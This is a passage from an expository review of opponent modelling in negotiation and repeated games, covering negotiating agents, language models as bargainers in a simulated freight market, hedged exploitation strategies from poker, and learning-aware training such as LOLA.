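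MiCRO came tenth in the league, with an average of 0.640. Renting then treated the choice of agent as a game in which two people each pick one of the 19 agents to negotiate for them. If both pick MiCRO, each scores 0.820, and neither could do better by switching to another agent. SuperAgent was the only other agent for which this was true, with each person scoring 0.767. ChargingBoul, which won the league, scored 0.764 against MiCRO.

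MiCRO gained too little from opponents that concede easily. It scored 0.875 against one such opponent, AgentFish, while ChargingBoul scored 0.943 and SuperAgent 0.966. It also failed to reach agreement with some tough opponents. It averaged 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent, while DreamTeam109Agent averaged 0.435. Renting concludes that learning helps mainly when there are weaker opponents to exploit, and that learners may lose their advantage if only strong opponents remain.

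How well a rule like MiCRO performs also depends on the type of scenario. MiCRO had beaten the strongest entries from several earlier competitions, in which many scenarios were so symmetrical that two sides conceding step by step would end up near a balanced deal. The 2022 scenarios were less symmetrical, but in about a third of them two MiCRO agents would still have reached the highest possible combined score. In such scenarios, an agent can find a good deal without knowing the other side's preferences.

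### Trained negotiators in a crowded market

In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) compared nine kinds of programmed negotiator in a simulated freight market, where shippers pay carriers to transport goods. Each shipper bargained over a price with each carrier, with six turns a side. A matching procedure then paired shippers with the cheapest carriers, and carriers with the best-paying shippers, as far as possible. Unpaired agents earned nothing.

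Four of the nine agents show how much forecasting was worth. The first conceded by a fixed schedule, with no opponent model. The second used the other side's latest offer to estimate what price it would accept, then calculated the best offer. The third did the same but used a trend line through all the offers so far. The fourth learned by reinforcement, in separate one-to-one negotiations. The table shows how many dollars above the going rate each agent earned on average as a carrier.

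| Carrier | Equal numbers | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed concession schedule | −45.8 | −18.5 | −62.1 |
| Forecast from the latest offer | 79.8 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Forecast from the trend | 83.5 | 113.8 | 64.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.4 | 142.0 | 40.8 |

As carriers, the two forecasting agents earned at least $97 a day more than the fixed schedule in every market. This gain doesn't measure the value of an opponent model alone, because the forecasting agents also searched for the best price and the fixed schedule did not. The more elaborate forecast was not consistently better than the simple one, and with equal numbers on both sides the difference was not statistically significant.

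Among shippers, the fixed schedule did just as well as the two forecasting agents. With equal numbers, it averaged $1,094 against their $1,083 and $1,056, and none of these differences was significant. Forecasting therefore gave a clear gain on only one side of the market.

The reinforcement-learning agent beat all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it found a partner only 16 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in the balanced market. The shippers it faced included the kinds it had trained with, but competition from other carriers was new to it. In training, it had bargained with one shipper at a time and no rival could take the deal by asking for less, so it had learned to hold out for a high price.

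De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained another agent in the same way but with one or two rivals present. As a carrier, it found a partner at least 92 percent of the time in every market but earned only between $29 and $36. As a shipper, it earned significantly less than all eight others in two of the three markets. In one negotiation the researchers traced, it opened by offering about 94 percent of the highest price it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. They attribute this to a flaw in the training, which always showed the agent the same neutral value for the state of its other negotiations, so it never learned to take them into account.

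### Language models against fixed rules

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also put nine language models into a smaller version of this market, for 40 simulated days in each role. The models competed on the same side of the market as the programmed agents they were compared with, rather than bargaining against them, and both dealt with the same counterparts. Each model saw its own price limits and the offers so far.

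The language models earned significantly less than two of the strongest programmed agents, the trend forecaster and an agent trained to imitate it, in 32 of 36 comparisons, and never earned significantly more. They did worse than the fixed concession schedule in 10 of 18 comparisons, better in 4, and about the same in the rest. As shippers, eight of the nine models earned less than the fixed schedule. Two of the four wins came from models that often failed to produce a valid offer in time and scored zero for the day, which beat the schedule's average loss of $61 as a carrier. Those two wins are therefore not evidence of good bargaining.

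The exception was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which averaged $1,264 a day as a shipper, more than any programmed agent, although the difference was not significant. As a carrier it made $25, compared with $64 for the trend forecaster. All nine models are open-weight, date from 2024 and early 2025, and ran on a single workstation, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that a written rule of a few lines competed well with the models' own offers.

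*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents based on GPT-4o, and programmed Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, in a game with changing offers. The Bayesian agents captured the most surplus, while the GPT-4o agents earned about as much as people. People tended to look for fair exchanges, whereas the GPT-4o agents made generous proposals that others were likely to accept, a tendency that an opponent could exploit if it noticed.

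The number of deals a model makes is a poor measure of its bargaining, because late deals are worth less. In supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore also measured how many rounds the models took and what share of the possible gains remained after losses from delay. In theory, rational bargainers in that setting agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile.

None of these averages shows whether a model adapts to its opponent. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested this more directly in a price negotiation where any price from $225,000 to about $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. People opened near the middle of that range and settled at about $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000 whichever side they were on, so as sellers they settled near the lowest price they could accept. Depending on the set-up, the models were either rigid or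 too accommodating, and they did not adjust their position to suit the negotiation.

A better test of adaptation would change only the opponent's behaviour, as *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does. It can make its simulated opponent more urgent about reaching a deal without changing the range of prices that both sides would accept. An agent that earns more from the urgent opponent is then responding to its behaviour, since there is no more money to divide.

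A perfect forecast can help a language model a great deal, as it did when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's actual beliefs in hide-and-seek. Hide-and-seek is a game of pure conflict, so a player who knows the opponent's next move has little left to decide. In the car negotiations, a seller who knew what the buyer wanted still had to decide what to ask for in return, and the extra knowledge didn't help it.

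## Using an opponent model without being ruled by it

An agent in the demand game can lose money by ignoring its opponent. For example, a player who always asks for 5 loses money against a rule that always demands 7. Adapting to the opponent can also lose money, because a strategic opponent can reduce a learner's earnings to 1 crown a round. Several methods let an agent profit from its opponent model while limiting how much it can lose by relying on the model.

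### Trusting the model with probability *p*

Much of this work comes from two-player poker, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such *zero-sum* games, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, the *value* of the game, whatever the opponent does, but it wins little extra from a weak opponent. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its average result falls below the value of the game against the opponent that hurts it most.

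Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that in each hand its opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. It then chooses the strategy σ that does best in this modified game:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \Big[\,p\,u(\sigma,\text{model}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\tau}\,u(\sigma,\tau)\Big],$$

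where *u* is the agent's average winnings and τ is any strategy the opponent could use. With *p* = 0 the model drops out and the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. With *p* = 1 it plays a plain best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each, and calculated responses to every model. One program, A60, was a failed experiment that played very badly. The table shows how three strategies did against it and against the other programs in the tournament, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 of these units per hand.

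| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (approximate) | 93 | 51 |
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 7 |

The best response won 23 times as much from A60 as the equilibrium program did, but it lost to all the other opponents, including another failed experiment. Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the restricted response's exploitability was close to 100. The restricted response gave up most of the best response's winnings from A60 and roughly broke even against the other opponents.

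The method guarantees that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than the restricted response. If one did, it would do better in the modified game whenever the opponent followed the model and no worse when the opponent didn't, so the restricted response would not have been the best choice there.

An agent still has to know which model applies. The seven restricted responses averaged winnings of between 43 and 78 against all eight opponents, while the equilibrium program averaged 56. Johanson and colleagues therefore had a player choose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In matches of 1,000 hands, this player won more than the equilibrium program did from two unfamiliar opponents. A player that chose among four plain best responses did badly against the same two opponents.

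### When the model is better in some places than others

Using a single value of *p* treats the whole model as equally reliable, although an agent sees some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this can make hedging worse than using no model at all. With a model built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising *p* made the restricted response easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent.

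Their *data-biased response* sets the trust separately for each situation. In one version, the agent that has seen the opponent act *n* times in a situation trusts the model there with probability

$$P_{\max}\times\frac{n}{s+n},$$

where *s* sets how much evidence the agent wants and *P*<sub>max</sub> caps its trust. With *s* = 1 and no cap, trust is 0 in a situation the agent has never seen, 50 percent after one observation and 90 percent after nine. Another version raised trust in equal steps over the first ten observations. It gained very little from 100 or 1,000 observed games, but it became only slightly more exploitable by using them.

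The formula can also be interpreted in terms of invented starting counts, such as the one count per demand in earlier examples. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data-biased response does best under the least favourable starting counts, as long as these total no more than *s* in each situation, so the agent doesn't have to guess the right counts.

### Limits on what the agent can lose

Another approach, *safe exploitation*, sets how much the agent may lose instead of how far it trusts the model. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe it as aiming to profit from the opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that an agent can do this by tracking what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never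 risking more than that. If those mistakes have gained it 10 chips, the agent can play a strategy that might lose 10.

The guarantee requires starting from an equilibrium strategy, which is available only in small games. Programs for full-sized poker use approximate equilibria, so their strategies are exploitable even before they adapt to an opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes *adaptation safety*, a looser standard under which adapting must not make the strategy more exploitable.

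Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combined restricted responses with a fixed limit on losses. Their agent counts an opponent's habit as a weakness only when the data clearly separate it from equilibrium play. It then calculates restricted responses for several values of *p* and how much each could lose to the worst possible opponent. It plays one only if that loss is within the limit, here 0.15 chips a hand. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the limit.

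They tested this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, with 24 programmed opponents and 800 hands against each.

| Agent | Average gain per hand over equilibrium | Exploitability of its worst strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
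| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |

A restricted response was better than mixing a best response with equilibrium play, because the mixture could lose far more for almost the same gain. The budget added little here, since a fixed *p* of 0.5 happened to stay within it and earned nearly as much. But a designer couldn't have known this beforehand, and in another comparison *p* = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 percent.

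Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that showed an obvious weakness and then switched to the best response to the agent. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

This caution requires a lot of data. If an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in equilibrium play, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to be sure of the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Among 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a slightly larger game, it gained nothing from three opponents that a perfect response would have beaten by at least 1.3 chips a hand, because their mistakes came up too rarely.

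A budget for departing from a baseline strategy can also cover a whole session. In *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the budget is fixed and larger departures use up more of it. Before each departure, the agent estimates what the same amount of budget could earn later. In Leduc hold'em, it took 78 percent of the profitable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63 percent for a version that ignored future opportunities.

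When the opponent's recent actions differ too much from its earlier ones, this agent returns to the baseline. A forgetting factor handles the same problem by changing the agent's beliefs about the opponent, whereas this agent changes how much it relies on its beliefs.

### Hedging a demand

The poker methods assume that whatever hurts one player helps the other, which isn't true in bargaining. Suppose an agent's model predicts a demand of 5, and the agent trusts the model with probability *p*. If the agent assumes the opponent will otherwise do the most harm possible, it has to allow for a demand of 9. Asking for 5 then earns 5*p* on average, while asking for 1 always earns 1. The agent should therefore ask for 5 if *p* is above 0.2 and for 1 if *p* is below 0.2, and no demand in between is ever best.

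An opponent who demands 9 out of malice earns nothing unless the agent asks for 1, so the agent might instead assume that the opponent will otherwise best-respond. Asking for 5 then always earns 5, while asking for 9 earns 9(1 − *p*), so the agent should ask for 9 if *p* is below about 0.44. The same doubt about the model therefore leads to the lowest possible demand or the highest, depending on what the agent assumes about an opponent it can't predict.

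Damer and Gini developed *Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety*, a hedged response for games that aren't zero-sum. It accounts for the agent's confidence in its prediction and for an opponent that best-responds, and it adds a safety margin to limit the worst-case loss. In the demand game, the agent can guarantee itself only 1 crown a round, so a margin that protects this amount protects very little.

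### Several roles in one agent

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, set three requirements for a learning agent. Against opponents of a chosen type, it should earn close to the maximum possible, which they call *targeted optimality*. Against a copy of itself, it should do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Against any other opponent, it should earn at least roughly its security level. In the demand game, two copies could meet the second requirement with any split that uses all 10 crowns.

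The chosen opponent type reacts only to the last *k* rounds, and includes tit for tat and many simple rules for raising and lowering demands. A player that assumes its opponent's behaviour is constant would always defect against tit for tat in the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, and earn 1 a round instead of 3.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm, *Manipulator*, opens with a version of Littman and Stone's Godfather, which offers the opponent a deal and punishes refusals. It also varies its actions to see how the opponent reacts. If those reactions fit an opponent with a short memory, Manipulator calculates the most profitable sequence of actions against it. If they don't, it keeps the offer as long as it is earning what it should, and otherwise best-responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action. Whenever its average payoff falls below its security level, it switches to the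 strategy that guarantees that level.

The drawback is the time it takes to explore how the opponent reacts. In the demand game, there are nine possible histories to test if the opponent reacts to the agent's last demand, 81 if it reacts to the last two and 729 if it reacts to the last three. The agent must observe each history several times. Powers and Shoham's experiments lasted 200,000 rounds.

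Experimenting can also permanently reduce what the agent can earn, because some opponents never forgive a high demand and the agent can't recognise them without making one. Powers and Shoham account for this by comparing the agent's earnings with the most it could still earn after its opening moves.

Manipulator earned more than any other algorithm when playing against itself, and came first in almost every kind of game Powers and Shoham tried. Only Godfather did better in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game similar to chicken. They explain that Godfather didn't confuse its opponents by experimenting and waited longer for them to adapt.

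Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, designed *M-Qubed*, an algorithm that doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs. It estimates each action's long-run payoff after each possible outcome of the last round, much as Littman and Stone's learners did. All its estimates start at the highest possible value, so it keeps trying ambitious options until the results lower their estimates. These high starting estimates made the largest difference when M-Qubed played against copies of itself.

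To limit losses, M-Qubed compares its total payoff with what its security level would have brought by now. The shortfall *L* may not exceed a tolerance *L*<sub>max</sub>. M-Qubed acts on its estimates most of the time, but plays its safe strategy with probability

$$\beta = \left(\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)^{10}.$$

M-Qubed plays safe with a probability of 0.1 percent when its shortfall is half the tolerated limit, and 35 percent when it is 90 percent of the limit. Once the shortfall reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays safe for the rest of the game. Its total expected loss is therefore bounded against every opponent, so in a long game its average payoff can't stay below its security level.

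Crandall and Goodrich compared M-Qubed with 16 other learning algorithms in twelve games of 300,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, and the next best had 0.600. But it did poorly in games where a player gains by insisting on its favourite outcome. In *battle of the sexes*, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so, it came tenth with 0.800, and the winner had 0.941.

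The demand game resembles battle of the sexes in this respect, and its safe strategy is to ask for 1. After too many clashes with an opponent that always demands 7, M-Qubed would ask for 1 in every remaining round, even though it could get 3.

### Holding out to see whether the opponent gives way

An agent facing a demand of 7 can take 3 a round, or it can hold out at 5 for a while in case the opponent isn't really committed. Holding out for *k* of the *N* remaining rounds costs 3*k* crowns. If the opponent then comes down to 5, the agent earns 2 more in each round that is left. If π is the chance that the opponent yields, the test is worthwhile when

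$$2\pi(N-k) > 3k.$$

With 60 rounds left, a 10-round test is worthwhile only if π, the probability that the opponent gives way, is above 0.3. This threshold depends heavily on the opponent's demand, because the agent has less to lose by testing a greedy opponent. The table shows the thresholds with 60 rounds left.

| Opponent demands | Hold out for 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
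| 6 | 36% | 80% | never worthwhile |
| 7 | 14% | 30% | 75% |
| 8 | 6% | 13% | 33% |
| 9 | 2% | 5% | 13% |

The timing of the test also matters. Suppose the opponent is a learner that plans one round ahead and started with a count of one for each demand. If the agent has asked for 3 in each of the first 10 rounds, the learner expects another 3 and demands 7. If the agent then demands 5 for 4 rounds, the learner will come down to 5. This costs the agent 12 crowns and gains it 92 over the remaining 46 rounds.

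If the agent waits until it has asked for 3 in 30 rounds, the learner changes its response only after 12 lost rounds. The agent loses 36 crowns in those rounds and gains 36 over the remaining 18, so it only breaks even. A 10-round test at this point would be worse, because the agent would give up two rounds too early and mistake a learner for a fixed rule.

A strategist who knows how long the test will last can wait for it to end. If the agent holds out for 10 rounds and then gives way, a strategist who demands 7 throughout earns 350 crowns in 60 rounds, more than the 300 from an even split. If the agent holds out for 18 rounds, the strategist earns only 294 by waiting and would do better to ask for 5 from the start. Unbending strategies resist extortion in a similar way, by making it unprofitable. Against a rule that never yields, however, the longer test leaves the agent with 126 crowns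 instead of the 180 it would earn by giving way at once.

The agent can also give way in only some rounds. Suppose that, while the opponent keeps demanding more than 5, the agent asks for 3 in a random 70 percent of rounds and for 5 in the rest. The opponent then earns an average of 4.9 a round by demanding 7, 4.2 by demanding 6 and 5 by demanding 5. It does slightly better by asking for 5, and can learn this from its own payoffs without knowing the agent's plan. Against a rule that never yields, the agent earns 126 crowns over 60 rounds. A learner might take a long time to notice a difference of 0.1, so the agent may have to give way less often, and would then earn less if the opponent turns out to be a fixed rule.

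### Training agents to expect others to learn

To time a test like this, the agent has to predict how the opponent will learn from it. An ordinary learner doesn't attempt this. Learning-aware training includes the other player's learning in what the agent maximises. Write φ for the agent's strategy, ψ<sub>*m*</sub> for the other player's strategy in game *m*, and *J* and *J*′ for their payoffs. In a simplified form, the agent chooses φ to maximise

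$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(\phi,\psi_m), \qquad \text{where}\quad \psi_{m+1}=\psi_m+\alpha\,\frac{\partial J'(\phi,\psi_m)}{\partial \psi_m}.$$

The second equation describes an ordinary learner, which after each game moves its strategy a step of size α in the direction that raises its own payoff. That direction depends on φ, so the agent accounts for how its strategy affects what the other player learns. If the agent lost four rounds to bring a learner down from 7 to 5, it would record a profit of 80 crowns, while an ordinary learner would record only the four losses.

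A well-known early version is LOLA (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent simulates one or more learning steps by the other player and adjusts its own strategy to do well after them. This requires access to the other player's strategy and an assumption about how that player learns.

The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, don't need this access. They use the record of many consecutive games to learn how their behaviour changes the other player's, and to work out whether that player is a naive learner or another learning-aware agent.

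A naive learner updates its strategy from a batch of games played in parallel, so any single action barely affects what it learns. The method adds up these small effects across the batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of agents without this correction, the whole group ended up defecting.

When both agents are learning-aware, the outcome depends on how far ahead each one looks. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents that simulated only a few learning steps ended up cooperating. With many steps, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. Meulemans and colleagues then paired one of the agents that simulated 20 steps with a new naive learner, and the agent extorted it.

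Each LOLA agent starts its simulation from the other's current strategy. After a few steps, the simulated player still resembles the actual opponent, which is also trying to extort. After many steps, it has become a naive learner that gives in to extortion. The agents that simulated more steps therefore relied on a worse opponent model, and they did better once they also gave weight to the payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

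Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, whose agents announce a learning rule before the strategist plays, also found an efficient method for maximising an agent's payoff against the worst of its possible opponents. The agent starts with an optimistic estimate of the payoff it can secure and restarts with a slightly more cautious one whenever that payoff proves unattainable. Its average payoff approaches the best worst-case payoff that any learning rule could achieve.

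The method doesn't require the announced rule to have no regret. Without that requirement, the best rule to announce in the demand game is a commitment to demand 9, so the agent gains the most by not learning at all, unless the other player has also committed.
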